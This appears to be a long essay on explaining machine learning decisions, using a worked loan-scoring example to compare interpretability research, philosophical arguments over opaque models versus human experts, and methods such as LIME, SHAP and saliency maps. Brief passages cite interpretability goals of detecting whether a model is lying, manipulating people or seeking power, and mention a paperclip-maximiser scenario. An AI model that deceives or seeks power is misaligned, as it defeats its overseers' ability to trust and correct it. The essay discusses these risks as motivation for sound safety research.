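An investigator with full access can also test the model on people who could not exist. The model will return a score for a 21-year-old with 15 years in the same job, even though the training data contained no similar case. A more realistic change may be too narrow. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, suggest testing for ethnic bias by changing the name on a patient's profile. They caution that ethnicity is complex and few aspects of it are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. Ethnicity may also have affected the patient's schooling, income and address, which the altered profile leaves unchanged.

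Even a realistic re-run shows what a model does without showing why. A longer job history would raise our applicant's score, but that does not mean short job histories cause people to default. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that when several facts overlap, a model uses the ones that predict best, even if they don't cause the outcome. They also imagine a firm where a hostile workplace lowers women's productivity. A model trained on the firm's records would predict lower productivity for women, but the firm could not learn from it whether a better workplace would change that.

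Kleinberg and colleagues nonetheless call screening algorithms far more transparent than human screeners. They argue that a screener follows mechanically from the choices people made for the trainer, so those choices limit what it can do. That is a good reason to examine the choices, but they don't reveal which patterns the training found. Testing every input is also impossible. Two yes-or-no facts about an applicant allow only four combinations, but 50 allow more than a quadrillion. Models that read scans or text have vastly more possible inputs, so a tester may miss the ones that cause trouble.

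### Recording and altering activations

Looking inside a network might reveal what such tests miss. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has spent years trying to work out what the parts of neural networks do. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he explains why he thinks his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli, and the recordings are noisy. Olah can record every unit in a network as it processes millions of images, and the units are unchanged when he returns to them later. A network's weights also show which units are connected, how strongly, and whether each connection excites or inhibits the next unit. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect to which, and even a complete map would not tell them the strength of each connection or whether it excites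 or inhibits.

Image networks are also easier to examine because they reuse the same weights across different parts of a picture. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, contain only about 1,000 distinct units. A small team can study each of them. By comparison, the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons.

Researchers can also change a unit and see what happens. Suppose an engineer holds the activation of the loan model's unit that penalises having both problems at zero, then runs our applicant's details again. Her score rises from 50 to 65 and the lender approves her. Her details are the same as before, so this unit made the difference between approval and refusal. Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on or off with optogenetics, but nobody can remove one consideration from a loan officer's mind and ask her to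 decide again. Olah mentions an experiment in which Hilton and colleagues disabled certain features in a network that played a game, which made it blind to one kind of enemy but left its other abilities intact.

Researchers can copy a network exactly, so they can check each other's findings on the same network. Olah and his collaborators found that a particular unit in InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone with a copy can test that claim. Two neuroscientists who study different brains never study the same neuron, and they lose access to a neuron when they remove the probe or the animal dies. In a dispute over a loan, an expert for the applicant could repeat the lender's experiment on a copy of the model.

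### The hope of reading networks

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying how its units connect. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah said that his field understood some parts of networks well enough to write their weights by hand. His highest hope was to understand a powerful system completely and confirm that nothing inside it was unsafe. Less ambitiously, he hoped researchers might understand only one part of a system, such as whether it was manipulating someone, or catch some problems some of the time, which would at least give developers a chance to start again.

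In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which would examine a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for other weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor does with a patient. He would bet strongly on having such a tool within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". These predictions come from a company that hopes to profit from explaining its models' decisions, as Amodei acknowledges. He also worries that AI may advance too quickly for the research to keep up.

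Brain research gives optimists another argument. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain acted as a reward and changed the animal's behaviour. They had only a few crude electrodes and could not copy the brain, pause it or run it again. Researchers can do all of this with a network and can reach every part of it, so they should be able to learn much more. But finding a region that produces a reward is much easier than explaining how the brain uses it. Brains may also be easier to study in one respect, because the same regions tend to do the same jobs in different people, and even in different species. A discovery about one brain therefore helps with the next. Olah has found some similar regularities in networks, where the same features and connections can form even after training on different data.

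### Why complete access is not enough

An engineer can read every number in a network and still be misled, as the weight on debt in our loan model showed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but people struggle to read. Someone with the compiled program has everything needed to run it, but still has to figure out what each part is for.

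Examining a large network takes an enormous amount of work. In the 2021 interview, Olah said that the largest piece of a network his field had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. He hoped that patterns would recur often enough to save much of the work, and that people would work very hard if the stakes were high enough. Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had identified over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized language model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

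Neuroscientists have seen that good access can achieve little without the right methods. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an account of a conference where Olah spoke, a neuroscientist agrees with him that language models are easier to study than brains. The neuroscientist also describes a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried to understand a microprocessor with the methods of neuroscience. They failed, although engineers had designed every part of the chip. These methods may therefore need to change before they can explain networks, however good the recordings are.

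Networks are also easier to examine partly because of how developers currently build them. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* points out that developers could store a network's weights in physical artificial neurons instead of digital files that anyone can copy. Researchers might then be unable to copy a network exactly and run it again. Developers could also build systems whose units fire at different times, as neurons do, and these would be much harder to interpret.

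The kind of scan Amodei wants would mainly help developers and auditors, who need to know whether a model is safe to use. Our applicant could not use it to find out whether refusing her was justified, because that depends on how often borrowers with both problems default, which can't be determined from the network's activations.

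## Must a model explain itself if a human expert need not?

Courts, banks and hospitals rely on experts who cannot say exactly how they reach their decisions. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to demand more from a model. Others reply that models are opaque in ways people are not, or that a good enough track record can replace an explanation.

### The case against a double standard

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to use any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if these were less accurate. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, objected that human decision-makers in those fields do not meet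 this standard either. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. People who make decisions about others have to justify them with reasons. Nobody asks them to describe what happened in their brains.
2. They could not do so anyway, because much of their thinking is hidden from them and the reasons they give are sometimes wrong.
3. Models that assess borrowers or defendants do the same job as these people, or help them do it, so explanations of both should serve the same purpose.
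4. Developers can produce explanations of this kind for models, for instance by listing the factors that counted for and against an applicant.
5. The standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, and not on whether a person or a machine decides, unless there is a strong reason to treat them differently.
6. Anyone who accepts such reasons from a person should therefore accept them for a model. To demand the model's inner workings as well is a double standard.

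Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour to clarify what they mean by a reason. The physical stance explains an object by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how its parts work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, a good explanation is that she overspent last week and is saving to buy a house. A full account of her brain would be far longer and would not help her friends understand why she stayed in.

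For our loan applicant, a physical explanation would describe the currents in the lender's computer. A design explanation would mention the unit that takes off 15 points when both problems are present. An intentional explanation would treat the model as if it believed that high debt and a short job history make a borrower risky. Zerilli and colleagues think intentional explanations are the right kind for justifying a decision. They borrow car insurance examples from Binns and colleagues. One lists the driver's age, experience and night-time trips with plus or minus signs to show how much each affected the predicted risk of an accident. Another is the counterfactual that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.

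Evidence that people misreport their reasons does not by itself support a lower standard for models. If loan officers often give the wrong reason for a refusal, a bank could check their decisions more closely. Consistency requires holding people and models to the same standard, but it does not determine how high that standard should be.

Zerilli and colleagues also allow for exceptions. They say that a stricter standard for models would probably be justified if models became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. It might also be justified if models can be made more transparent than people, but they knew of nobody who had argued this. Kleinberg and colleagues made that argument the following year. If they are right, this exception may apply to any lender that can cheaply store its model and training data.

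### When the mechanism matters

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that reasons are not enough to explain some failures. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent a false reading to the software that adjusted the plane's angle, and the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was pointing too far up and "decided" to correct it. An engineer who knew only this would not know what to fix. The design made the software rely heavily on one sensor, so a single fault could bring down the plane.

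Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour sometimes needs this kind of explanation too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than a wish to insult people would. But scientists can seldom trace a person's decision to the wiring of the brain, while engineers can often examine an algorithm's design and change it. People are also more responsible for the algorithms they design than for how other people think. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that a stricter standard for algorithms should be the default, but that other considerations could override it, such as the benefits of a powerful model that nobody can make transparent.

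The crash shows why investigators need to know how a system works, but it doesn't show that every passenger needs to know. Zerilli and colleagues could accept this, since their main concern is justifying decisions to the people affected. Investigators may not get such a clear answer from the design of a neural network, because nobody writes its weights the way Boeing's engineers wrote the rules their software followed.

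Günther and Kasirzadeh have a further argument about what they call proper black boxes, whose "reasons" nobody can put into ordinary words. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures made up of 1,200 inputs, each giving the colour of a pixel. One of the features it computes might be

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. Perhaps the network would have detected a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but the same change might make no difference in the next picture. Dennett allows explanations by belief only when they reliably predict what a system will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that they don't predict reliably here, which leaves only the network's design to explain its output.

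The insurance examples avoid this problem because drivers already know what night-time driving is. However, if nobody can interpret the formula, a complete description of the design will not help a user much either. Some networks may be opaque in this way only until researchers study them more closely. For example, Olah and his collaborators found a car-detecting unit in an image network.

### Reasons that commit the person who gives them

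A reason can also affect what the person who gave it does next. Suppose a loan officer tells our applicant, "I refused you because of your short job history," then approves someone with the same debt who started work last month. Colleagues who notice will call the officer inconsistent. To avoid this, the officer has to apply the same reason to later applicants, even if something else led to the original refusal. Some philosophers call this mindshaping and argue that people who explain themselves also commit to acting on the reasons they give, so those reasons can become more accurate over time.

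Later experiments on choice blindness offer some support. Participants who had defended a photograph they had rejected tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues misled some participants about which side of a political issue they had supported. Many did not notice and defended the opposite view. Their attitudes changed for at least a week, especially if they had given reasons.

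A separate program that explains a model does not change how the model makes decisions. If the program wrongly reports that a refusal was due to the applicant's age, the model will go on using whatever it used before. A user accustomed to human explanations may assume otherwise and trust the program too much.

But the officer's commitment comes too late for the applicant who received the false reason. It can also turn an invented reason into a lasting policy, whether or not the policy is good. A stored model can give the same score to the same application every time without social pressure. The lender can make the commitment instead. If the lender promises never to refuse anyone for high debt alone, an auditor can test that promise by running the model on past applications, but an officer's promise is much harder to test.

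### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if models are as transparent as people, that doesn't make it reasonable to treat them alike, because it also matters what the hidden processes might do. Human thinking evolved slowly, in similar environments, and works in much the same way in everyone. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes. Hill's extreme example is the fear among some researchers that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of carrying out its instructions, which no human decision-maker would do. A more ordinary worry is that a model might discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect than familiar human prejudices.

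Experts are less alike than this suggests. Slovic's two stockbrokers, for example, disagreed. But a client could have guessed that one would care more about price charts and the other about company accounts. It would be harder to guess that a model might treat a spoon as evidence of chocolate sauce, as one image classifier did.

Hill adds that the difference could disappear if AI systems changed as slowly as people and became equally predictable after long observation. A lender can even keep its model from changing at all, which it cannot do with a loan officer. People might then be able to rely on the model's record, if that record was good evidence of what the model would do next.

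### A tested record instead of an explanation

Doctors already rely on many treatments because the treatments work, even when they don't know how. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. London thinks it matters more to patients that something works than that their doctor knows why. Less accurate models put patients at risk, so he says that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for this. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) criticises London's 2019 argument.

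Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancers and had a higher death rate than the control group, so the researchers stopped the trial early. On this view, a hospital should test a model against standard care and use it only for the tasks on which it has done well, as it would with a drug.

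In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a similar position called computational reliabilism. A reliabilist holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if nobody can follow the process. A doctor can therefore have good grounds to believe an opaque model's diagnosis if evidence from outside the model shows that the model is reliable.

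Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can provide such grounds. Suppose a hospital uses a second program, P, to explain how an opaque model, A, classifies skin cancers. P might relate the size, shape and colour of a mole to A's diagnosis. The doctor then needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly, and if P is also opaque, the doctor has the same problem with P as with A. This objection does not apply to models that need no second program, such as our loan formula. It also seems inconsistent to accept A because of its record but reject P because it is opaque. The doctor could test P by checking how well it predicts what A will do with altered pictures.

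A track record can also measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a health-care algorithm that underestimated Black patients' need for care. A hospital that tested only the algorithm's cost predictions would have found little wrong.

### What a record has to cover

To avoid this mistake, Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, recommends starting with a contract that specifies what people are trusting a model to do and on what data. A lender's contract might be that at least 95% of the applicants it approves next year will repay. Shen expresses the model's trustworthiness as a probability

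P(S = 1 | B)

where S is 1 if the model fulfils the contract and 0 if it does not, and B is the available evidence about its behaviour. The evidence comes in what Shen calls behaviour certificates, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion. For example, if rotating a photograph makes a model misclassify it, a developer can conclude that other rotated photographs will probably cause mistakes too.

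The conclusion must not go further than the evidence. Developers of early medical models often tested them on data from one hospital and wrongly concluded that they would work at another. Shen would grade certificates by how well the conclusion follows, how relevant it is to the contract and how easily people can understand it.

Shen also distinguishes four levels of access to a model, which people involved with our lender could have:

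| Level | Access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the model exists | An applicant who thinks an officer assessed her |
| 1 | Knows about it but has limited ability to run it | An applicant who has seen her own score |
| 2 | Can run it on any data | An auditor with a sealed copy |
| 3 | Can run it and follow how it works | An engineer who understands the formula |

Shen argues that level 2 is enough to judge whether a model deserves trust. If trust depends only on what the model will do, someone who can run it on any data can gather the evidence they need. Understanding how it works is not enough by itself when the model or the task is complicated, just as programmers need to run complicated software as well as read the code.

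This makes level 2 sufficient in principle, but Shen admits that it can take enormous effort in practice. Someone who understands a model may be able to predict its failures with little or no new data, and may recognise that it is unfair before settling on an exact definition of fairness. Interpretability can therefore be very useful even if it is not strictly necessary.

### Cancer screening and the Riemann hypothesis

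Researchers have compared outcomes directly in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer to help decide whether one or two radiologists should read the scan, and marked suspicious areas for them.

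Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. According to a 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer, interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

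On this evidence, a screening programme could reasonably consider using the software without knowing how it recognises a tumour. But the trial tested radiologists and software together, so it does not show that the software would be safe alone. A woman also cannot learn from the averages whether the radiologists and software were right about her own scan.

In mathematics, people can sometimes check an individual output without knowing anything about the model's record. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a previously unproved 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI). The proof, which Alpöge found with the company's model, Claude, was 17 million lines long, but it was in Lean, a language that lets a computer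 check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, reported that further computer checks had confirmed both this proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version.

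People can accept the result without knowing how Claude found the proof or how often it makes mathematical mistakes. They do have to trust the checking software and make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Both are much easier than understanding Claude. The check establishes that the hypothesis is true, though a mathematician may still want a proof that shows more clearly why.

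A doctor has no equivalent way to check every diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area is cancer, but doctors do not biopsy every woman whose scan looks normal, so they may discover a missed cancer only months or years later. Lenders cannot check at all whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### Changed conditions and rare failures

People cannot check most diagnoses and loan decisions immediately, so they have to assume that a model will perform as well as it did in the past. Suppose our lender tested its model during an economic boom, when people with short job histories often defaulted. Then a large factory closes and many reliable workers have to start new jobs. The model still deducts the same number of points for a short job history, although it is now a weaker sign that someone will default. A loan officer who has heard about the closure might realise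 this at once. An engineer who knows about the penalty could also question it before the lender has new repayment records. Someone who knew only the model's past accuracy would have less reason to suspect a problem.

Serious failures may also be too rare for a test to find. Suppose that a failure has probability p in each case and that cases are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n cases is

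(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on a proportion p of scans, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent scans is about 5% when p is 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 scans can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If hospitals used the model on a million scans, it could still fail on about 3,000 of them.

Large trials have the same difficulty with unusual patients. If one woman in 1,000 had an implant that made the screening software miss cancers, about 53 of the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group of the Swedish trial would have had it. At a rate of six cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would expect only 0.3 cancers among those 53, so probably none of them would have had a cancer for the software to miss.

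Radiologists also have blind spots, but not all the same ones. A radiologist who overlooks one type of tumour puts her own patients at risk, and a colleague may notice what she missed. If many hospitals use the same software, one fault can affect patients in all of them. Zerilli and colleagues respond to concerns about scale by pointing out that some people, such as supreme court judges, also make decisions affecting millions. They would apply stricter standards whenever the stakes are higher, with measures such as independent reviews and regular monitoring. By that reasoning, widely used medical software should meet a very strict standard, even without a special rule for machines.

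### When a less accurate model might be better

Even a model that keeps its accuracy will not help patients if doctors ignore it. Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors may therefore get better results from a less accurate model they can understand. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even though following it would lead to better results. Algorithm aversion is more common among experts, after people see the algorithm make a mistake, and when they find it opaque.

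Here is an invented example. Doctors are right in 80% of cases alone, an opaque model is right in 92%, and an interpretable model is right in 88%. If doctors follow a model in a share f of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise use their own judgement, their accuracy is

f × m + (1 − f) × 80%

where m is the model's accuracy. Following the opaque model half the time gives 86%. Following the interpretable one 90% of the time gives 87.2%, so the less accurate model leads to better decisions.

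The interpretable model's advantage disappears if experience or training leads doctors to follow the opaque model in 70% of cases, because they would then be right 88.4% of the time. The calculation also assumes that doctors follow good and bad advice equally often. An interpretable model would be more valuable if it helped them recognise its mistakes, but Shen cites research in which people were worse at correcting the mistakes of interpretable models.

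Doctors may also want a model for a purpose that does not require the highest accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. Knowing why the system chose an area could help them more than a small gain in accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues object to always putting accuracy first, though they do not reject opaque models altogether. In 2023 they noted little evidence that even very accurate medical AI improved patients' health. The Swedish trial has since provided stronger evidence that AI can help radiologists find cancer, although finding more cancers does not by itself show that women live longer. Such trials are a better guide than accuracy alone because they include how doctors respond to the software. Some researchers also deny that hospitals have to choose between accuracy and interpretability,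 since an interpretable model may be just as accurate.

### What an affected person can ask for

Better average results may not be enough for the person a decision affects. Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable diagnosis alone does not justify a treatment. A doctor also has to consider what is desirable for the patient, who may prefer a less effective treatment with milder side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also discuss the difference between having grounds to believe a result and being justified in acting on it in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear opaque models.

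The gap is wider in lending, because the lender and the applicant may want different things. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, but a lender might be content to refuse some reliable borrowers if this is cheaper than assessing them carefully. Our applicant can therefore ask for what Hatherley and colleagues call a justification, which shows why the lender's rule is reasonable, as well as an explanation, which shows how the rule led to her refusal. The lender could justify its 15-point penalty with records showing that borrowers with both problems default especially often, but those records would not show her that the penalty was the reason she fell below 60.

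Individual reasons also help people correct mistakes. Suppose the lender's decisions are right for 95% of applicants. That leaves 500 mistakes in every 10,000 decisions, and the overall figure does not show who they affect. One applicant affected might be a man with high debt who has worked for the same firm for ten years, but whose file wrongly says he started last year. The model gives him 50 points and the lender refuses him. He has nothing specific to challenge if the lender tells him only that its model is 95% accurate, but if it tells him his job history is too short, he can send proof of his start date, and his score will rise to 70.

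He does not need to see the formula for this, which supports Zerilli and colleagues' view that ordinary reasons can be enough. But the reason has to be accurate. If the lender had blamed his income, which the model does not use, he probably would not have checked the date.

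## Can an opaque model be explained afterwards, or must it be built to be understood?

A lender can read the reason for a refusal directly from a short formula, but it needs a second program to work out which inputs mattered in a large neural network's decision. The main programs of this kind measure different things, so they can give different reasons for the same refusal. Some researchers conclude that important decisions should rely only on models that people can understand without such a program.

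### Fitting a simple formula to similar cases

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works with any model because it only needs to run it. The idea is that a model may be too complicated to summarise as a whole but still behave simply around a single case. The program takes these steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture.
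2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple formula to the outputs, usually a sum of a few inputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
5. It reports the numbers in that formula as the explanation.

Our loan model has only four possible applicants. Suppose LIME gives our applicant a weight of 1, anyone who differs from her in one respect a weight of 1/4, and the typical applicant, who differs in both, a weight of 1/16. The best-fitting sum is then

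score ≈ 89.6 − 22D − 17J

This gives our applicant 50.6, close to her real score of 50, but it gives the typical applicant 89.6 instead of 80. The explanation is local, so it is only meant to hold for cases like hers. It also depends on how quickly the weights fall. If all four applicants count equally, debt lowers the score by 17.5 points and a short job history lowers it by 12.5. If the other applicants have almost no weight, these reductions approach 25 and 20 points. Someone has to choose the weights, and the loan model does not determine which choice is right.

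The choice is harder with real data. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) explains that for tables of numbers, LIME draws its copies from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the whole dataset. This distribution is the same for every case, so only the weights make the result local.

LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This pattern was an accident of the dataset, so the model would probably do worse on messages from other sources, and its test score didn't show this.

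Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. No simple sum will fit a model whose behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the one being explained. Greying out one patch at a time will not explain why a model labels brownish photographs as "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

### Dividing the lost points between inputs

Another popular method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat a model's inputs as the people and its output as the payment. The method starts from a reference score and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. It does this in every possible order and averages the change that each input makes. The result for input i is its Shapley value:

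φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Take the typical applicant, who scored 80, as the reference. With two inputs there are two orders:

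| Order | Change due to debt | Change due to job history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first (80 → 70 → 50) | −10 | −20 |
| Job history first (80 → 75 → 50) | −25 | −5 |
| Average | −17.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to the 30-point difference between our applicant and the typical one. In effect, the method assigns half of the 15-point penalty for having both problems to each one.

Lundberg and Lee show that only this way of sharing out the points has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They point out that LIME with its usual weights can violate the first or third property.

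The proof does not determine which reference to use. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with someone who has an equally short job history but little debt, and who scored 75. Job history is now the same for both, so it gets 0, and debt gets −25. Our applicant made this same comparison with the colleague who started work in the same month.

In practice, the reference is usually an average over many people. Suppose half of all applicants were born abroad and, as in the earlier example, 20% have high debt and 40% have short job histories. The average score is then 74.8, and our applicant's shortfall of 24.8 points divides into 16.4 for debt and 8.4 for job history.

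Related inputs cause another difficulty. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average score of people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. Our applicant was born abroad. If the lender's records include birthplace, this definition gives −16.8 to debt, −6.8 to job history and −1.2 to birthplace. The formula does not use birthplace, but it gets a share because applicants born abroad more often have short job histories. To simplify the calculation, programs often assume that inputs are unrelated, and birthplace then correctly gets 0. But they then run the model on people who could not exist, like the 21-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

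### Highlighting parts of a picture

For pictures, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The gradient is quick to compute because training already uses the same calculation. The maps tend to look noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the picture and averages the resulting maps.

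A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Integrated gradients, another variant, starts from a blank picture, moves to the real one in small steps and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies that average by how much the pixel has changed.

The loan formula shows the difference if we let D and J vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Our applicant's gradient is −25 for debt and −20 for job history, while integrated gradients gives −17.5 and −12.5. D and J rise together on the path from the typical applicant to her, so the formula's last term, 15 × max(0, D + J − 1), stays at zero until both reach ½. The gradients are therefore −10 and −5 over the first half of the path and −25 and −20 over the second, and integrated gradients averages the two halves. In this example, the averages equal the Shapley values.

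### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to an input that would produce a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it and change the next one. A lender can give such an explanation without revealing how its model works.

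Correcting either problem alone would have got our applicant approved. Less debt would have added 25 points, and a longer job history would have added 20. These gains add up to 45 points, although she is only 30 points below a typical applicant, because both include the 15-point penalty that disappears when either problem is corrected.

| Method | Question it answers | Debt | Job history |
|---|---|---|---|
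| Shapley values, typical applicant as reference | How do the two problems share the 30 lost points? | −17.5 | −12.5 |
| Shapley values, reference with a short job history | Why did she score less than someone whose job is just as new? | −25 | 0 |
| Shapley values, average applicant as reference | Why did she score below average? | −16.4 | −8.4 |
| LIME, with the weights above | Which simple formula best fits applicants like her? | −22 | −17 |
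| Gradient | How would her score respond to a slight change? | −25 | −20 |
| Counterfactual | What single change would have won approval? | Less debt (75) | Longer history (70) |

Every row is correct for our loan model, but a lender that reported only one could mislead her. If she read that her job history counted for 0, she might not realise that she could wait a few years and apply again.

Counterfactuals seem the most useful for the applicant, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they are not enough for important decisions. The best counterfactual is the change she would find easiest, but the lender does not know whether she would rather pay off $5,000 or look for a better-paid job, and she may not know until she tries.

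### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map that outlines a bird can look convincing without explaining the network, because a program that detects edges will also outline the bird, and it has no connection to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether maps depend on the network they are supposed to explain.

In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the maps each time. This destroys what the network learned, so a faithful map should change. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.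 With integrated gradients, the bird's outline remained visible after several layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. The network memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

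*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that these results depend on the task. Its new tests used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. The method may be more useful than the original tests suggested.

Even a faithful map shows only where the network found its evidence. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same photograph of a dog. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar point about medicine in a 2021 article in The Lancet Digital Health. A map may highlight the part of a chest X-ray where a doctor would look for pneumonia, but the doctor cannot tell whether the network responded to signs of infection, the edge of the heart or some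 texture that no human would notice. People tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that current methods could not justify trust in individual decisions, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead. They still considered explanations useful for checking a model across many cases.

### Explanations that contradict each other

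For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures was rank agreement, the share of the most important inputs that two methods put in the same position. For the top 11 words in news articles, it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For pictures, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked large patches similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for individual pixels was only 0.001.

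Some of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. On the tables of data about defendants and borrowers, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with another method that multiplies gradients by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, while the second divides the output among the inputs. Our loan example shows that these results can differ even when both are right.

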